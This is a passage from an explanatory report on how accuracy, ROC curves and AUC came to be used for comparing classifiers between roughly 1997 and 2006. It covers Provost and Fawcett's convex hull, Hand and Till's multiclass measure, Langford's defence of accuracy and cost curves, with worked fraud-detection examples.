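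Duncan's test is also lenient. For nine algorithms with the same true performance, its 5% setting gives up to a 34% chance of at least one false difference. Bradley reduced this risk by using the test only when the analysis of variance had found a significant difference. Even so, the number of groups is weak evidence for AUC. AUC produced more groups than accuracy on three data sets, the same number on two and fewer on one.

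### Small samples and coarse curves

Several of the data sets were small for this kind of comparison. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study would need 176 patients with a disease and 176 without it per curve to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between areas of 82.5% and 90%. Only the breast cancer and diabetes data sets had that many. But their calculation assumes that each method is tested on different patients. Bradley tested all his classifiers on the same patients, so he needed fewer.

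The class imbalance was also mild. Positives made up 25% of the bleeding data and at least a third of every other set, compared with 4.4% in the larger oil slick data and about 5% in the charity mailing. So Bradley's experiments did not test whether AUC was a useful guide when positives were very rare.

Some of the areas were too low because the curves had too few points. Most ROC curves bow upwards, so straight lines between widely spaced points cut off part of the area. For an observer with a d′ of 2, the full curve has an area of 0.92. The trapezoidal rule gives 0.90 with only three points between the corners, at false positive rates of 5%, 16% and 36%, and 0.84 with only the 16% point.

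Bradley noticed this problem with the quadratic discriminant on the diabetes data. Its curve had only about three useful points, so he warned that its AUC of 76.3% was an underestimate. The classifier ranked fourth by accuracy but seventh by AUC, just behind two algorithms with areas of 79.4% and 80.2%. The missing points could explain at least part of its lower AUC rank. He suggested choosing the settings more systematically instead of using equal steps.

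For the decision trees, the results depended on how Bradley drew the curves as well as on the algorithms. He drew each curve by joining the results of several differently pruned trees. No single score ranked all the patients, so the area under the curve was not strictly the probability of ranking a pair correctly. He could instead have scored each patient by the share of positives in the patient's leaf, much as Bradford and colleagues did a year later when they estimated probabilities from unpruned trees.

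This weakens the paper's most striking result. With an AUC of 48.7%, C4.5's family of heavily pruned trees did no better than chance on the bleeding data, but scores from an unpruned tree might have ranked cases better. Duncan's test on that data set found significant differences only between C4.5 and the other eight classifiers, so the significant AUC result depended heavily on how Bradley varied one algorithm.

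### When Bradley would not use AUC

Bradley wrote that the best way to choose a classifier for a particular application was the Neyman-Pearson method rather than AUC. In this method, the user fixes the required true positive rate and then chooses the classifier and threshold with the highest specificity, or fixes the specificity and chooses the highest true positive rate. He had noticed in his own plots that two classifiers could have curves with similar areas even though one had a lower error rate at the point a user needed.

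Bradley recommended AUC as "one of the best ways" to evaluate a classifier when researchers needed a single number or had not yet decided on an operating point. A 2018 German paper on tools for predicting reoffending, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikationen im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation*, quotes the recommendation but leaves out the words about the operating point. Bradley also limited his conclusions about the algorithms to medical problems like the ones he had tested, with mostly continuous measurements and overlapping classes.

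Bradley published the full ROC curves alongside the areas, so other researchers could look for differences that are lost in a single number. Provost and Fawcett later used the curves to show that no algorithm was best under all operating conditions on any of the six data sets.

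## Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi's case against accuracy, 1997 to 2001

Since their work on telephone fraud, Provost and Fawcett had wanted a way to compare classifiers without knowing the exact costs of errors. They presented one, the ROC convex hull, at a data-mining conference in 1997. *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, 1998) used ROC analysis to compare standard algorithms on standard benchmark data. The paper reported "serious concerns" about using accuracy, both to choose a classifier for use and to draw scientific conclusions about algorithms.

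Provost and Fawcett set out the method in full in a 2001 journal article, which they wrote largely while working for the telephone company Bell Atlantic. They added proofs and drew on the 1998 results and Bradley's curves.

### What accuracy takes for granted

According to Provost and Fawcett, anyone who evaluates a classifier by accuracy assumes that the classes will be fairly balanced wherever the classifier is used, that their proportions will stay constant, and that a false positive is as serious as a false negative.

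Constant proportions matter because a change in the class mix can reverse a ranking. In the signal-detection example, the cautious criterion became the more accurate one once signals were rare. Balanced classes are a rule of thumb rather than a mathematical requirement. If both kinds of error are equally serious, minimising the number of errors is the right goal even when negatives outnumber positives 999 to one. Provost accepted this in *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, a contribution to the 2000 workshop on class imbalance. When 99% of the data belong to one class, he wrote, giving every case that label is "the intelligent thing to do" for an algorithm designed to maximise accuracy.

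Provost thought that much of the apparent difficulty with rare classes came from treating a learned classifier as a black box that outputs labels. Many algorithms also produce a score that can serve as a rough probability, so users who know the misclassification costs and class proportions can replace the usual 50% threshold with a better one. He had seen many studies that demonstrated a problem with imbalanced data and then solved it by copying rare cases or discarding common ones. Most had not checked whether moving the threshold would have been enough. He allowed that rebalancing might also improve what an algorithm learns.

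Provost and Fawcett argued that the assumptions behind accuracy rarely hold for a given task. They doubted that the costs of the two kinds of error are ever equal, and pointed out that levels of fraud and customer responsiveness change over time and from place to place. Even a good estimate of these conditions can be out of date by the time a company finishes building its system. Adjusting the class proportions, as Breiman and his colleagues did, helps only when the costs are known.

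Alternatively, the assumptions might be false but harmless. If the most accurate classifier's ROC curve dominated all the others, that classifier would be at least as good as the others whatever the costs and class proportions. Researchers could then use accuracy to find the best classifier even though accuracy did not measure what users cared about. Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi tested in 1998 whether this happens in practice.

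### Lines of equal cost

An ROC plot leaves out costs and class proportions, so a user needs a way to bring them back in when choosing a classifier. Provost and Fawcett did this with straight lines. Let p(p) and p(n) be the shares of positive and negative cases, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates. The average cost per case is

expected cost = p(p) × (1 − TPR) × c(FN) + p(n) × FPR × c(FP)

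Suppose classifier 2 catches more positives than classifier 1 but also raises more false alarms. The two have the same expected cost if the saving on missed positives equals the extra cost of false alarms:

p(p) × c(FN) × (TPR₂ − TPR₁) = p(n) × c(FP) × (FPR₂ − FPR₁)

Rearranging this gives the slope of the line that joins their points on the ROC plot:

(TPR₂ − TPR₁) / (FPR₂ − FPR₁) = c(FP)p(n) / [c(FN)p(p)]

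The right-hand side depends only on the operating conditions, so for any given conditions, classifiers with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with this slope. Provost and Fawcett called this an iso-performance line. Lines nearer the top left corner have lower expected costs. The lines of equal accuracy that Swets drew in 1986 are the special case in which the two kinds of error cost the same.

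In their example, negatives outnumber positives five to one. If the errors have equal costs, the slope is 5, so accepting one more percentage point of false positives is worthwhile only if it adds more than five points of true positives. If a missed positive costs 25 times as much as a false positive, the slope is 5/25, or 1/5, and one more point of true positives is worth up to five points of false positives. Steep lines favour cautious classifiers near the left edge of the plot, and shallow lines favour classifiers that predict positive more often.

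The bank's two fraud detectors show the same relationship. The original catches 80 of 100 frauds and raises 300 false alarms among 9,900 honest transactions, while its rival catches 90 and raises 400. The rival's true positive rate is 10 points higher and its false positive rate is 1.01 points higher, so the line joining the two detectors has a slope of 9.9. With 99 honest transactions for every fraud, the detectors break even when a missed fraud costs 99/9.9, or ten, times as much as a false alarm, which matches the ratio calculated earlier.

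### Building the convex hull

If the operating conditions are known, the user can find the best classifier by sliding a line with the corresponding slope down from the top left corner until it touches a point. If they are unknown, the user can still find every point that a line of some slope would touch first. These points are the corners of the ROC convex hull, which looks like a string stretched over the top of the points.

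Suppose the bank has a third detector that catches 84 frauds and raises 350 false alarms. It catches more frauds than the original and raises fewer false alarms than the rival, so it seems a reasonable compromise. The bank can build the hull as follows:

1. Plot a point for each classifier, or one for each threshold if the classifier gives scores. Include the rule that never flags a transaction, at the bottom left, and the rule that flags everything, at the top right.
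2. Start at the bottom left and find the point with the steepest line to it. The original detector catches 80 frauds for 300 false alarms, or 0.27 frauds per false alarm. The third detector catches 0.24 and the rival 0.23, so the original is the next corner of the hull.
3. Repeat from the new corner. Moving from the original to the rival catches 10 more frauds for 100 more false alarms, or 0.10 per false alarm. Moving to the third detector catches 4 more for 50, or 0.08, so the next corner is the rival.
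4. Stop at the top right. From the rival, the only remaining move is to flag everything, which catches the last 10 frauds at the price of 9,500 more false alarms.

Provost and Fawcett recommended a standard program, QuickHull, which draws the same boundary and is fast enough for large numbers of classifiers.

The third detector catches 84 frauds with 350 false alarms. This puts it just below the hull, because the line between the original and the rival reaches 85 frauds at 350 false alarms. Whatever a missed fraud costs, at least one of the other two detectors is cheaper than the third, although neither beats it on both kinds of error. Provost and Fawcett called a similar result in one of their examples surprising.

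The slopes of the hull's edges show when each remaining option is best:

| Cost of a missed fraud, in false alarms | Slope of the line of equal cost | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3.75 | More than 26.4 | Never flag |
| 3.75 to 10 | 9.9 to 26.4 | Original detector |
| 10 to 950 | 0.10 to 9.9 | Rival detector |
| More than 950 | Less than 0.10 | Flag everything |

Maximising accuracy puts the bank in the top row, where it would use neither detector.

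The bank can use the table without a precise cost estimate. If its managers agree only that a missed fraud is between 20 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm, they should choose the rival. If their range is 5 to 50, the choice depends on the exact figure, and they may want a better estimate. In Provost and Fawcett's example of such a sensitivity analysis, there are five negatives for every positive, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, and a missed positive costs between $200 and $250. The slope then lies between 1/5 and 1/2, and one classifier is best across that range. If the slope could be anywhere from 1/5 to 3, any of three classifiers could be best.

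If fraud doubled to 2% of transactions and the detectors' two rates stayed the same, the hull would not change. There would be 49 honest transactions for every fraud instead of 99, so the cost ratios in the first column would fall by about half. The bank would have to look up its position again, but could do so without retesting the detectors.

In the seven-case example from the start of the report, there are four negatives and three positives, so the slope for equal costs is 4/3. The three thresholds that tied at five correct out of seven lie on an edge of the hull with that slope. Doubling the negatives raises the slope to 8/3. A line that steep touches the hull only at the threshold of 0.9, which was the single most accurate threshold after the doubling.

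Researchers who test hundreds of settings can also use the hull to decide which classifiers to keep. They can discard any new classifier that falls inside the hull, because no change in costs or class proportions would make it the best choice. If a new classifier falls outside, they redraw the hull and may be able to drop some older ones.

### A hybrid that changes with the conditions

A company that picks one classifier from the hull still has to guess its future operating conditions. In *Robust Classification Systems for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett (1998) proposed keeping all the classifiers on the hull and choosing among them at the time of use. They called the combination a hybrid classifier and wanted it to be robust, which they defined as performing at least as well as the best available classifier under any costs and class proportions.

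For expected cost, the proof uses the sliding line. As the line comes down from the top left, it always first touches the hull at a corner or along an edge with a corner at each end, so one of the stored classifiers always has the lowest expected cost of all those available. A user who knows the costs and class proportions can calculate the slope and select that classifier.

The hybrid can sometimes do better than any of the classifiers in it. Suppose the bank will accept no more than 350 false alarms. The rival raises too many, so the best single choice is the third detector, which catches 84 frauds. But the bank could run both the original and the rival, and toss a fair coin for each transaction to decide which label to use. On average, it would catch (80 + 90) / 2 = 85 frauds and raise (300 + 400) / 2 = 350 false alarms. With a biased coin, it could reach any other point on the line between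 the two detectors.

The same method works when staff can investigate only a limited number of alarms. The original flags 380 transactions and the rival flags 490. If the bank's investigators can handle 435, using the fair coin produces that many alarms on average, including the 85 frauds. Provost and Fawcett thought such limits were common, since marketing departments and people searching for documents also have time for only so many cases.

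Provost and Fawcett proved that the hull contains a best choice for a wide range of measures. The main condition is that the measure never gets worse when the true positive rate rises or the false positive rate falls. The result also holds when users set a single limit on false alarms or on the number of cases selected. Some combinations of limits can rule out the entire hull but still allow a classifier inside it, though Provost and Fawcett thought many realistic limits would not cause this problem.

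A user who doesn't know the operating conditions can adjust the hybrid by trial and error. Provost and Fawcett described it as having one knob, which the user turns one way to reduce false alarms and the other way to find more cases. This works best when the user learns about mistakes quickly. A bank learns of a false alarm as soon as investigators check it, but it may not learn of a missed fraud until a customer complains weeks later.

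Because of the coin toss, a bank could treat two customers with identical transactions differently, which it might find hard to justify to the one whose card it blocked. The limit of 350 false alarms also holds only on average, so some batches will exceed it. And if all the classifiers in the hybrid are poor, the hybrid makes the best use of them but still performs poorly.

### Testing whether one classifier dominates

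A hybrid would be unnecessary if one classifier usually dominated the rest. To test whether one did, Provost and colleagues chose ten data sets from the UCI repository. Each had at least 250 cases, and decision trees classified less than 95% of them correctly. The researchers generally treated the rarest class as positive, but for the Road data set they used the class "grass".

They compared four kinds of algorithm from MLC++, a software library that Kohavi had developed with colleagues:

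- MC4, a decision tree program similar to C4.5, which used the Laplace correction to estimate probabilities at the leaves
- bagged MC4, which combines many such trees
- naive Bayes, with continuous measurements divided into ranges
- nearest-neighbour methods with several different numbers of neighbours, in which closer neighbours had more influence

They used ten-fold cross-validation and, unlike Bradley, averaged the ROC curves from the ten folds rather than the areas.

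One classifier dominated on only one of the ten data sets, Vehicle, where bagged trees were best throughout. On some others, including Adult and Waveform-21, one classifier came very close to dominating. Very few of the 100 individual folds had a dominating classifier.

Provost and Fawcett listed the best classifier at each slope for four of the data sets. A low slope means that missed positives are serious errors or that positives are common.

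| Data set | Best classifier as the slope increases from zero |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Bagged trees throughout |
| Road | Naive Bayes up to 0.38, then bagged trees |
| CRX (credit applications) | Bagged trees up to 0.03, naive Bayes up to 0.06, bagged trees up to 2.06, then naive Bayes |
| Satimage (satellite images) | Naive Bayes up to 0.05, bagged trees up to 0.22, five neighbours up to 2.60, three up to 3.11, five up to 7.54, three up to 31.14, then bagged trees |

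Suppose the Satimage classifiers were used where there were nine negatives for every positive. With equal costs, the slope would be 9 and three nearest neighbours would be the best choice. If a missed positive cost ten times as much as a false alarm, the slope would be 0.9 and five nearest neighbours would be best. At 100 times the cost, bagged trees would be best, and at 1,000 times, naive Bayes. The most accurate classifier would therefore be the right choice in only the first of these four cases.

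Some of these changes are probably noise. It is hard to see why five neighbours should be better than three at slopes of 2 and 5 but worse at 3. If two classifiers are equally good, small random differences will usually make their measured curves cross somewhere, so finding no dominating classifier is weak evidence that the best choice changes with the conditions, especially in a single fold with few cases.

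The choice of data sets also affects how far the one-in-ten figure applies. Provost and colleagues left out data sets on which decision trees were at least 95% accurate. This excluded many easy problems, on which one classifier might be nearly perfect and dominate the others. It also excluded problems with very rare classes, where a trivial rule would have been over 95% accurate.

Even so, the test seriously weakened the argument for accuracy that the most accurate classifier is usually best. That argument requires evidence of dominance, and the test found no such evidence on nine of the ten data sets.

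Provost and Fawcett also found no dominating classifier on any of Bradley's six medical data sets. Bradley had not been looking for dominance, but he gave them the data behind his curves. Their article's main example used the three best classifiers from his bleeding data, each of which performed best under a different limit on the false positive rate. That data set was small, so chance could easily have produced some of the crossings between the curves.

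A list of the best classifiers does not show how much a user would lose by choosing the wrong one. On Adult and Waveform-21, where the curves were very close, the loss might be too small to matter.

### Two rankers with the same AUC

If the cut-off is uncertain, a simple solution might be to choose the classifier that ranks cases best and decide later how far down the list to go. Provost and Fawcett objected that which ranking is best can depend on how far down the user goes. Their example has 100 cases, 50 positive and 50 negative, and two ranking programs:

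- Ranker A recognises 20 of the positives and puts them at the top. It orders the other 80 cases at random.
- Ranker B recognises 20 of the negatives and puts them at the bottom. It orders the other 80 cases at random.

The next table shows how many positives each ranker would find on average, depending on how many cases the user selects from the top of the list.

| Cases selected | Positives found by A | Positives found by B |
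|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 27.5 | 25 |
| 50 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| 60 | 35 | 37.5 |
| 80 | 42.5 | 50 |

To select 40 cases, ranker A takes the 20 positives it has recognised and picks another 20 cases at random from the remaining 80. Since 30 of those 80 are positive, it finds 27.5 positives on average. Ranker B picks all 40 at random from the 80 cases it has not put at the bottom. Since 50 of those are positive, it finds 25 on average. A is better for selecting fewer than 50 cases, and B is better for selecting more.

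AUC does not distinguish between rankers A and B. Ranker A puts 40% of the positives above every negative and orders the rest at random, so its AUC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Ranker B puts 40% of the negatives below every positive and orders the rest at random, so its AUC is also 0.70. Accuracy does not distinguish between them either, since both are right on 70% of cases at their best thresholds. But a charity with only enough money for 20 letters should choose A, and a doctor who wants to clear 20 healthy patients without missing anyone who is ill should choose B.

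In a comparison like this, a user who picks the ranker with a slightly higher AUC could also pick the wrong one. If B recognised 22 negatives instead of 20, its AUC would rise to 0.72, but the charity would still find far more donors with A. Provost and Fawcett criticised AUC because the classifier with the largest area may not be the best under the user's own conditions. They made the same criticism of any single number, so they did not regard AUC as the replacement for accuracy.

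Like Provost and Fawcett, Bradley did not recommend using AUC to choose a classifier for a particular application. But when nobody had yet chosen an operating point, he recommended reporting the AUC, whereas they recommended keeping every classifier on the ROC convex hull until someone knew more about the application.

The hull has an advantage even for someone who cares about AUC. In the example, its corners are ranker A with a cut-off after 20 cases and ranker B with a cut-off after 80. A user who wants 50 cases can toss a fair coin for each case to decide which of these two rules to apply. On average, this selects (20 + 80) / 2 = 50 cases and finds (20 + 50) / 2 = 35 positives, compared with 31.25 for either ranker alone. The area under the hull is 0.82, compared with 0.70 for either ranker. Provost and Fawcett pointed out that no available classifier can have a larger area than the hybrid.

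But the hull does not help someone who has to choose one ranker now without knowing how many cases the eventual user will select, because both rankers are on it. If the areas differ, that person can choose the ranker with the higher AUC, though it may be the wrong choice for many users.

### Limits of the method

Provost and Fawcett defined the method only for two classes. Ashwin Srinivasan showed in 1999 that it could be extended to more, but each way of mistaking one class for another adds a dimension, so the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of classes. Three classes require six dimensions, and the 26 letters of the alphabet require 650. Nobody can inspect a plot with that many axes, and the hull also becomes much harder to calculate.

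The method also assumes that all errors of a given type cost the same, which is untrue of card fraud. Provost and Fawcett suggested weighting each case by its cost. For the bank, the true positive rate would then be the share of stolen money the classifier caught, rather than the share of frauds. The bank would need to know the relative costs of individual cases, but not how the cost of a typical fraud compares with that of a false alarm.

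Uncertainty in the curves was a harder problem. Researchers had studied ROC curve estimation much less thoroughly than error rate estimation, and Provost and Fawcett considered it an open question how best to draw a margin of error around a curve. Their margins showed the uncertainty in the true positive rate at each false positive rate, which suits a user who has set a limit on false alarms but not necessarily one who wants to minimise cost.

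The hull can make this uncertainty worse because it follows the highest points on the plot. If researchers test many classifiers on few cases, some will score above their true performance by luck, and those are the most likely to be on the hull. The proofs guarantee the hybrid's performance only if the measured rates are correct. Testing the hybrid again on new cases would show how much of its advantage was real.

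Some users need to understand why a classifier made a decision. Provost and Fawcett argued that at any one setting the hybrid is as easy to understand as the classifier it is using. They admitted that this argument is inadequate when the hybrid switches between two classifiers at random, or when someone wants to understand the system as a whole.

Replacing accuracy could also be computationally difficult for learning algorithms. *Complexity in the Case Against Accuracy* (Nock, 1999) studied this difficulty for several replacements, including ROC analysis, in programs that learn logical rules from examples.

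For researchers comparing algorithms on many data sets, the most immediate drawback was that the ROC convex hull might not identify a single best algorithm. John Langford noted in *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*, his summary of a discussion with Provost, that ROC curves do not always give an obvious order between two algorithms. In the 1998 experiments, a table of accuracies would have shown which algorithm was most accurate on Satimage, whereas the hull split the conditions into seven ranges and used four different classifiers to cover them.

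## How AUC became the usual replacement, 1999 to 2006

Authors who switched from accuracy to AUC could keep the usual table, with one number for each algorithm on each data set, whereas Provost and Fawcett's approach required them to replace the table with plots and explain which algorithm was better under which conditions.

Even the easier change was slow. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) counted the measures used in papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning that compared at least two classifiers.

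| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers comparing classifiers | 19 | 45 | 25 | 31 | 54 |
| Accuracy as the only measure | 68% | 60% | 80% | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy, alone or with others | 74% | 67% | 84% | 84% | 70% |
| Precision, recall and similar | 21% | 18% | 16% | 25% | 19% |
| ROC curves or AUC | 0% | 4% | 4% | 13% | 9% |

Going by the percentages, about 12 of the 174 papers used ROC curves or AUC, and about 114 used only accuracy. Demšar called this astounding, given the published criticism, but cautioned that some papers were hard to classify.

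He counted curves and areas in the same row, so readers cannot tell from his count whether authors were following Provost and Fawcett or Bradley. A few years later, Japkowicz wrote that ROC analysis itself had not had much success, but that AUC had become relatively popular, especially for data with class imbalance. Researchers who looked for a replacement therefore usually chose AUC, though most researchers still used accuracy.

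### An area for more than two classes

In *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, Hand and Till (2001) extended AUC beyond two classes by treating it as a count of correctly ordered pairs.

Their method requires a classifier that gives each case a score for every class. For two classes i and j, let A(i | j) be the probability that a random member of i has a higher score for class i than a random member of j does. A(j | i) is the same probability with the classes exchanged and the scores for class j. With only two classes the two probabilities are equal, but with more they can differ, so Hand and Till averaged them:

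A(i, j) = [A(i | j) + A(j | i)] / 2

For c classes, there are c(c − 1)/2 pairs of classes. The overall measure, M, is the average over all of them:

M = [2 / (c(c − 1))] × (sum of A(i, j) over all pairs of classes)

If a classifier scores 0.80 for healthy against mildly ill patients, 0.70 for mildly against severely ill, and 0.96 for healthy against severely ill, M is the average of the three, 0.82. Hand and Till compared classes in pairs because choosing the best class for each case would have required assumptions about costs and class frequencies.

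For the 26 letters of the alphabet, M replaces a plot in 650 dimensions with an average over 325 pairs. The average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a classifier separates every other pair of letters perfectly but guesses between O and Q. Its M is 324.5/325, or 99.8%. If all letters were equally common, its accuracy would be 96.2%, because it would get half of the Os and Qs wrong.

M and accuracy can also move in opposite directions as the number of classes grows. Hand and Till studied classes whose scores follow normal distributions at equal distances along a line. If neighbouring classes are one standard deviation apart, Hand and Till's formulas give an M of 0.76 for two classes and 0.88 for five, because distant classes are easy to tell apart. Accuracy falls from 69% with two classes to 51% with five.

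They then tested logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour method and a decision tree on eight data sets with two to ten classes. M and accuracy ranked the three methods differently on four of the data sets, not counting a tie on a fifth. On three of those four, the best method depended on which measure was used. Each result came from a single split into training and test cases, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

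Hand and Till presented AUC and the error rate as measures of different aspects of performance, not as rivals. They wrote that no single measure was perfect and that AUC could be misleading when ROC curves crossed. Hand later became one of AUC's best-known critics.

### Provost's own use of the area

Provost also reported AUC when he had no particular user in mind. In *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (2003), Perlich, Provost and Simonoff compared decision trees with logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of a case's attributes. They used 36 two-class data sets and trained each algorithm on progressively larger samples, up to 1.2 million cases in the largest data set.

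They noted that ROC analysis allowed precise comparisons under specified conditions, but wanted to know which algorithm ranked cases better in general. Bradley had used AUC for a similar reason. They warned that a model with a lower AUC could be the better choice for someone interested only in the top ten cases.

A single number also let them sort the data sets by difficulty. They used the highest AUC that any of their methods achieved on a data set to estimate how separable its classes were. Accuracy would have been unsuitable because it depends on the class distribution. The table below, counted from their results, shows which type of algorithm was better with the largest training samples.

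| Highest AUC by any method | Data sets | Better accuracy: trees / logistic regression / no clear winner | Better AUC: trees / logistic regression / no clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect for all methods | 3 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 3 |
| 0.85 or more | 20 | 18 / 1 / 1 | 16 / 2 / 2 |
| 0.80 or less | 13 | 2 / 6 / 5 | 1 / 8 / 4 |

Trees did better when the classes were easy to separate, and logistic regression usually did better when they were not. A flexible method such as a tree can exploit complicated patterns in clear data, but in noisy data it is more likely to learn chance patterns in the sample. On 15 data sets, the better method changed as the sample grew, usually in favor of trees.

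Perlich and colleagues had no data sets between 0.80 and 0.85, and they drew the dividing line after seeing the results. They also suggested that the two data sets where trees won despite low separability might have proved separable with more data. That explanation may be right, but it makes the rule harder to disprove.

Accuracy and AUC gave opposite winners on only one of the 36 data sets, so accuracy alone would have led to much the same conclusions in a broad comparison of the two families of algorithms. The exception was Adult, where the task is to predict whether people have high incomes. Trees overtook logistic regression in accuracy there at about 10,000 training cases but had not overtaken it in AUC at nearly 40,000.

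The choice of measure mattered more for how to build a tree. Pruning clearly improved accuracy on ten data sets and reduced it on one. Leaving the tree unpruned and applying the Laplace correction clearly improved AUC on 22 data sets and reduced it on two. Perlich and colleagues explained the reversal with two neighbouring leaves with estimated probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. Both predict "positive", so merging them doesn't change accuracy, but it discards information about which cases should rank higher. Researchers who had developed trees using only accuracy had been discarding this information.

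### A proof that AUC is better

In a 2003 conference paper, Charles Ling, Jin Huang and Harry Zhang wrote that they had proved AUC to be a better measure than accuracy. They defined two criteria for comparing the measures, based on how each would judge pairs of classifiers.

Consistency is how often the measures agree when both prefer one of the classifiers:

consistency = agreements / (agreements + disagreements)

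Discriminancy compares how often each measure breaks the other's ties:

discriminancy = (pairs that only AUC separates) / (pairs that only accuracy separates)

AUC counts as the better measure if consistency is above one half and discriminancy is above one.

Suppose a test set has three positives and three negatives, and a classifier labels the three highest-scoring cases positive. The positives and negatives can appear in 20 possible orders, which gives 190 pairs of orders to compare.

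| Result of the comparison | Pairs of orders |
|---|---|
| Both measures prefer the same order | 113 |
| The measures prefer different orders | 1 |
| Only AUC separates the two orders | 62 |
| Only accuracy separates the two orders | 4 |
| Neither separates them | 10 |

Consistency is 113/114, or 99%, and discriminancy is 62/4, or 15.5, so AUC passes both tests easily. In the one disagreement, the orders from highest score to lowest are:

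− + + − − + (accuracy 4/6, AUC 4/9)

\+ − − + + − (accuracy 2/6, AUC 5/9)

The second order has the higher AUC, but someone who can investigate only three cases would find two positives with the first order and one with the second.

In this example, accuracy is the right measure for anyone who acts on exactly the top three cases. Each missed positive comes with one false alarm, so the two kinds of error are always equal in number, and fewer errors mean less total harm however serious each kind is. For that user, AUC is wrong on one pair, misses a real difference in four, and separates 62 pairs whose members are equally good. Its finer distinctions are useful only to someone who might choose a different cut-off or who cares about the order itself.

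More generally, consistency is symmetrical, so it is no more a reason to prefer AUC than to prefer accuracy. A measure scores higher on discriminancy by breaking more ties, even if it breaks them badly. For example, a deliberately perverse measure, accuracy minus one thousandth of AUC, would beat AUC on both criteria. On the same 190 pairs, it never reverses accuracy's ordering, and it breaks the same 62 ties as AUC, each time in favour of the worse ranking.

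Ling and his colleagues proved a mathematical relationship between the two measures. To show that AUC was better for users, they would also have needed evidence about costs, cut-offs or the value of a good ranking, none of which their definitions include.

### Accuracy's defence

Some defenders of accuracy knew the arguments against it. John Langford, a machine learning theorist, discussed the question with Provost and listed the arguments for each side in *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC* (AROC is another abbreviation for AUC). He assumed that the user wanted to classify cases, not rank them.

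He argued in accuracy's favour that people immediately understand it. One additional mistake among the bank's 10,000 transactions lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, whichever transaction it is. The effect on AUC depends on the transaction. Moving a fraud from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers AUC by one percentage point, but moving an honest transaction from the bottom to the top lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points.

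Accuracy is also statistically more stable than AUC when one class is rare. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, however many of the cases are positive. By Hanley and McNeil's shortcut, an AUC of 90% also has a standard error of one point if 500 cases are positive, but nine points if only five are. Accuracy is stable here partly because those five cases hardly affect it, which was the critics' original complaint. Any measure of how well a classifier finds rare positives will be uncertain when the test set has only five of them.

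Langford also argued that accuracy directly measures the decisions a classifier makes, and that it extends easily to several classes and to errors with different costs. ROC curves, by contrast, describe performance at cut-offs the user may never choose, and become difficult with even three classes. A reader pointed out in a comment on the page that Hand and Till had already extended AUC to several classes. Langford was right that accuracy can be adapted to errors with different costs, but this requires knowing the costs, and researchers often didn't.

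The arguments for ROC curves were that (1) costs and class proportions are often uncertain, (2) usually no single algorithm is best for all of them, and (3) a user can adjust a classifier with a good curve at the last moment. Langford thought the first and third arguments also applied to AUC, but the second did not, because a single number cannot show where the best algorithm changes. In exchange, readers do not have to understand a complicated comparison.

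He found the possibility of late adjustment the most persuasive argument, but thought it supported a different conclusion. If users do not know their costs, researchers should build classifiers that rank cases, so that users can move the threshold. This is an argument about what a classifier should output. A bank could ask for scores, set its threshold once it knew its costs, and then judge the result by cost or accuracy at that threshold.

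Langford's distinction weakens the case for using AUC to measure finished classifiers. It is less damaging to Bradley's use of AUC to compare algorithms before anyone has chosen a threshold, because that comparison treats the algorithms as rankers.

### Why the number spread and the plots did not

In *Cost Curves*, Drummond and Holte (2005) observed that neither machine learning nor data mining had adopted ROC analysis as its standard evaluation method. They thought the plots did not show what researchers normally wanted to know, such as whether the difference between two classifiers is statistically significant, or when either is better than always predicting the same class.

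When both kinds of error cost the same, their cost curves plot the error rate against the share of positives. Each classifier becomes a straight line:

error rate = (false negative rate − false positive rate) × share of positives + false positive rate

The bank's original detector raises false alarms on 3% of honest transactions and misses 20% of frauds, so its line rises from 3% to 20% as the share of fraudulent transactions goes from 0% to 100%. The rival's line rises from 4% to 10%. The lines cross where about 9% of transactions are fraudulent. The original makes fewer errors below that share, and the rival makes fewer above it. The vertical gap between the lines is the difference in their error rates. The user can include unequal costs by rescaling both axes.

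One of Drummond and Holte's examples shows what a single accuracy figure can miss. On a Japanese credit data set, they compared C4.5 with 1R, a program that classifies each case by one attribute. The two programs were equally accurate on the data as collected, where 44.5% of applicants were positive, but 1R was better for any higher share of positives and C4.5 for any lower one.

Cost curves kept most of the information in an ROC plot, but they also didn't reduce performance to a single number. Drummond and Holte suggested that researchers liked single numbers because they could then count wins, losses and draws and declare one algorithm the best overall. They objected to AUC, as they did to accuracy, because it doesn't show the circumstances in which one classifier beats another.

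Demšar's comparison of two versions of C4.5 on 14 data sets illustrates this convenience. One version set the minimum leaf size to zero, and the other tuned it to improve AUC. He ranked the 14 differences in AUC by size and applied the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which compares the total rank of the gains with that of the losses. The gains from tuning totaled 93 and the losses 12. The smaller total had to be 21 or less for significance at the 5% level, so he concluded that tuning helped. The test needs one number per algorithm on each data set, so he could have used accuracy in the same way, but not ROC curves.

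His conference survey suggests that papers relied more on tables of results than on statistics computed from them. At most 10% of the papers in any year averaged results across data sets, and only 26% to 53% made any overall statistical comparison. AUC may have spread because it fitted existing tables, but this is an inference, since these counts don't show why authors chose it.

Convenience also does not explain why researchers chose AUC over other single-number measures. A likely reason is that AUC needed neither costs nor a threshold and, unlike precision, did not change with the class distribution. Japkowicz reported that Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil had compared a range of measures and found that root-mean-square error, the typical size of the errors in a classifier's probability estimates, correlated most closely with the rest. She suggested it as a compromise for researchers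 with no particular criterion in mind. AUC, however, could also be used with scores that were not probabilities.

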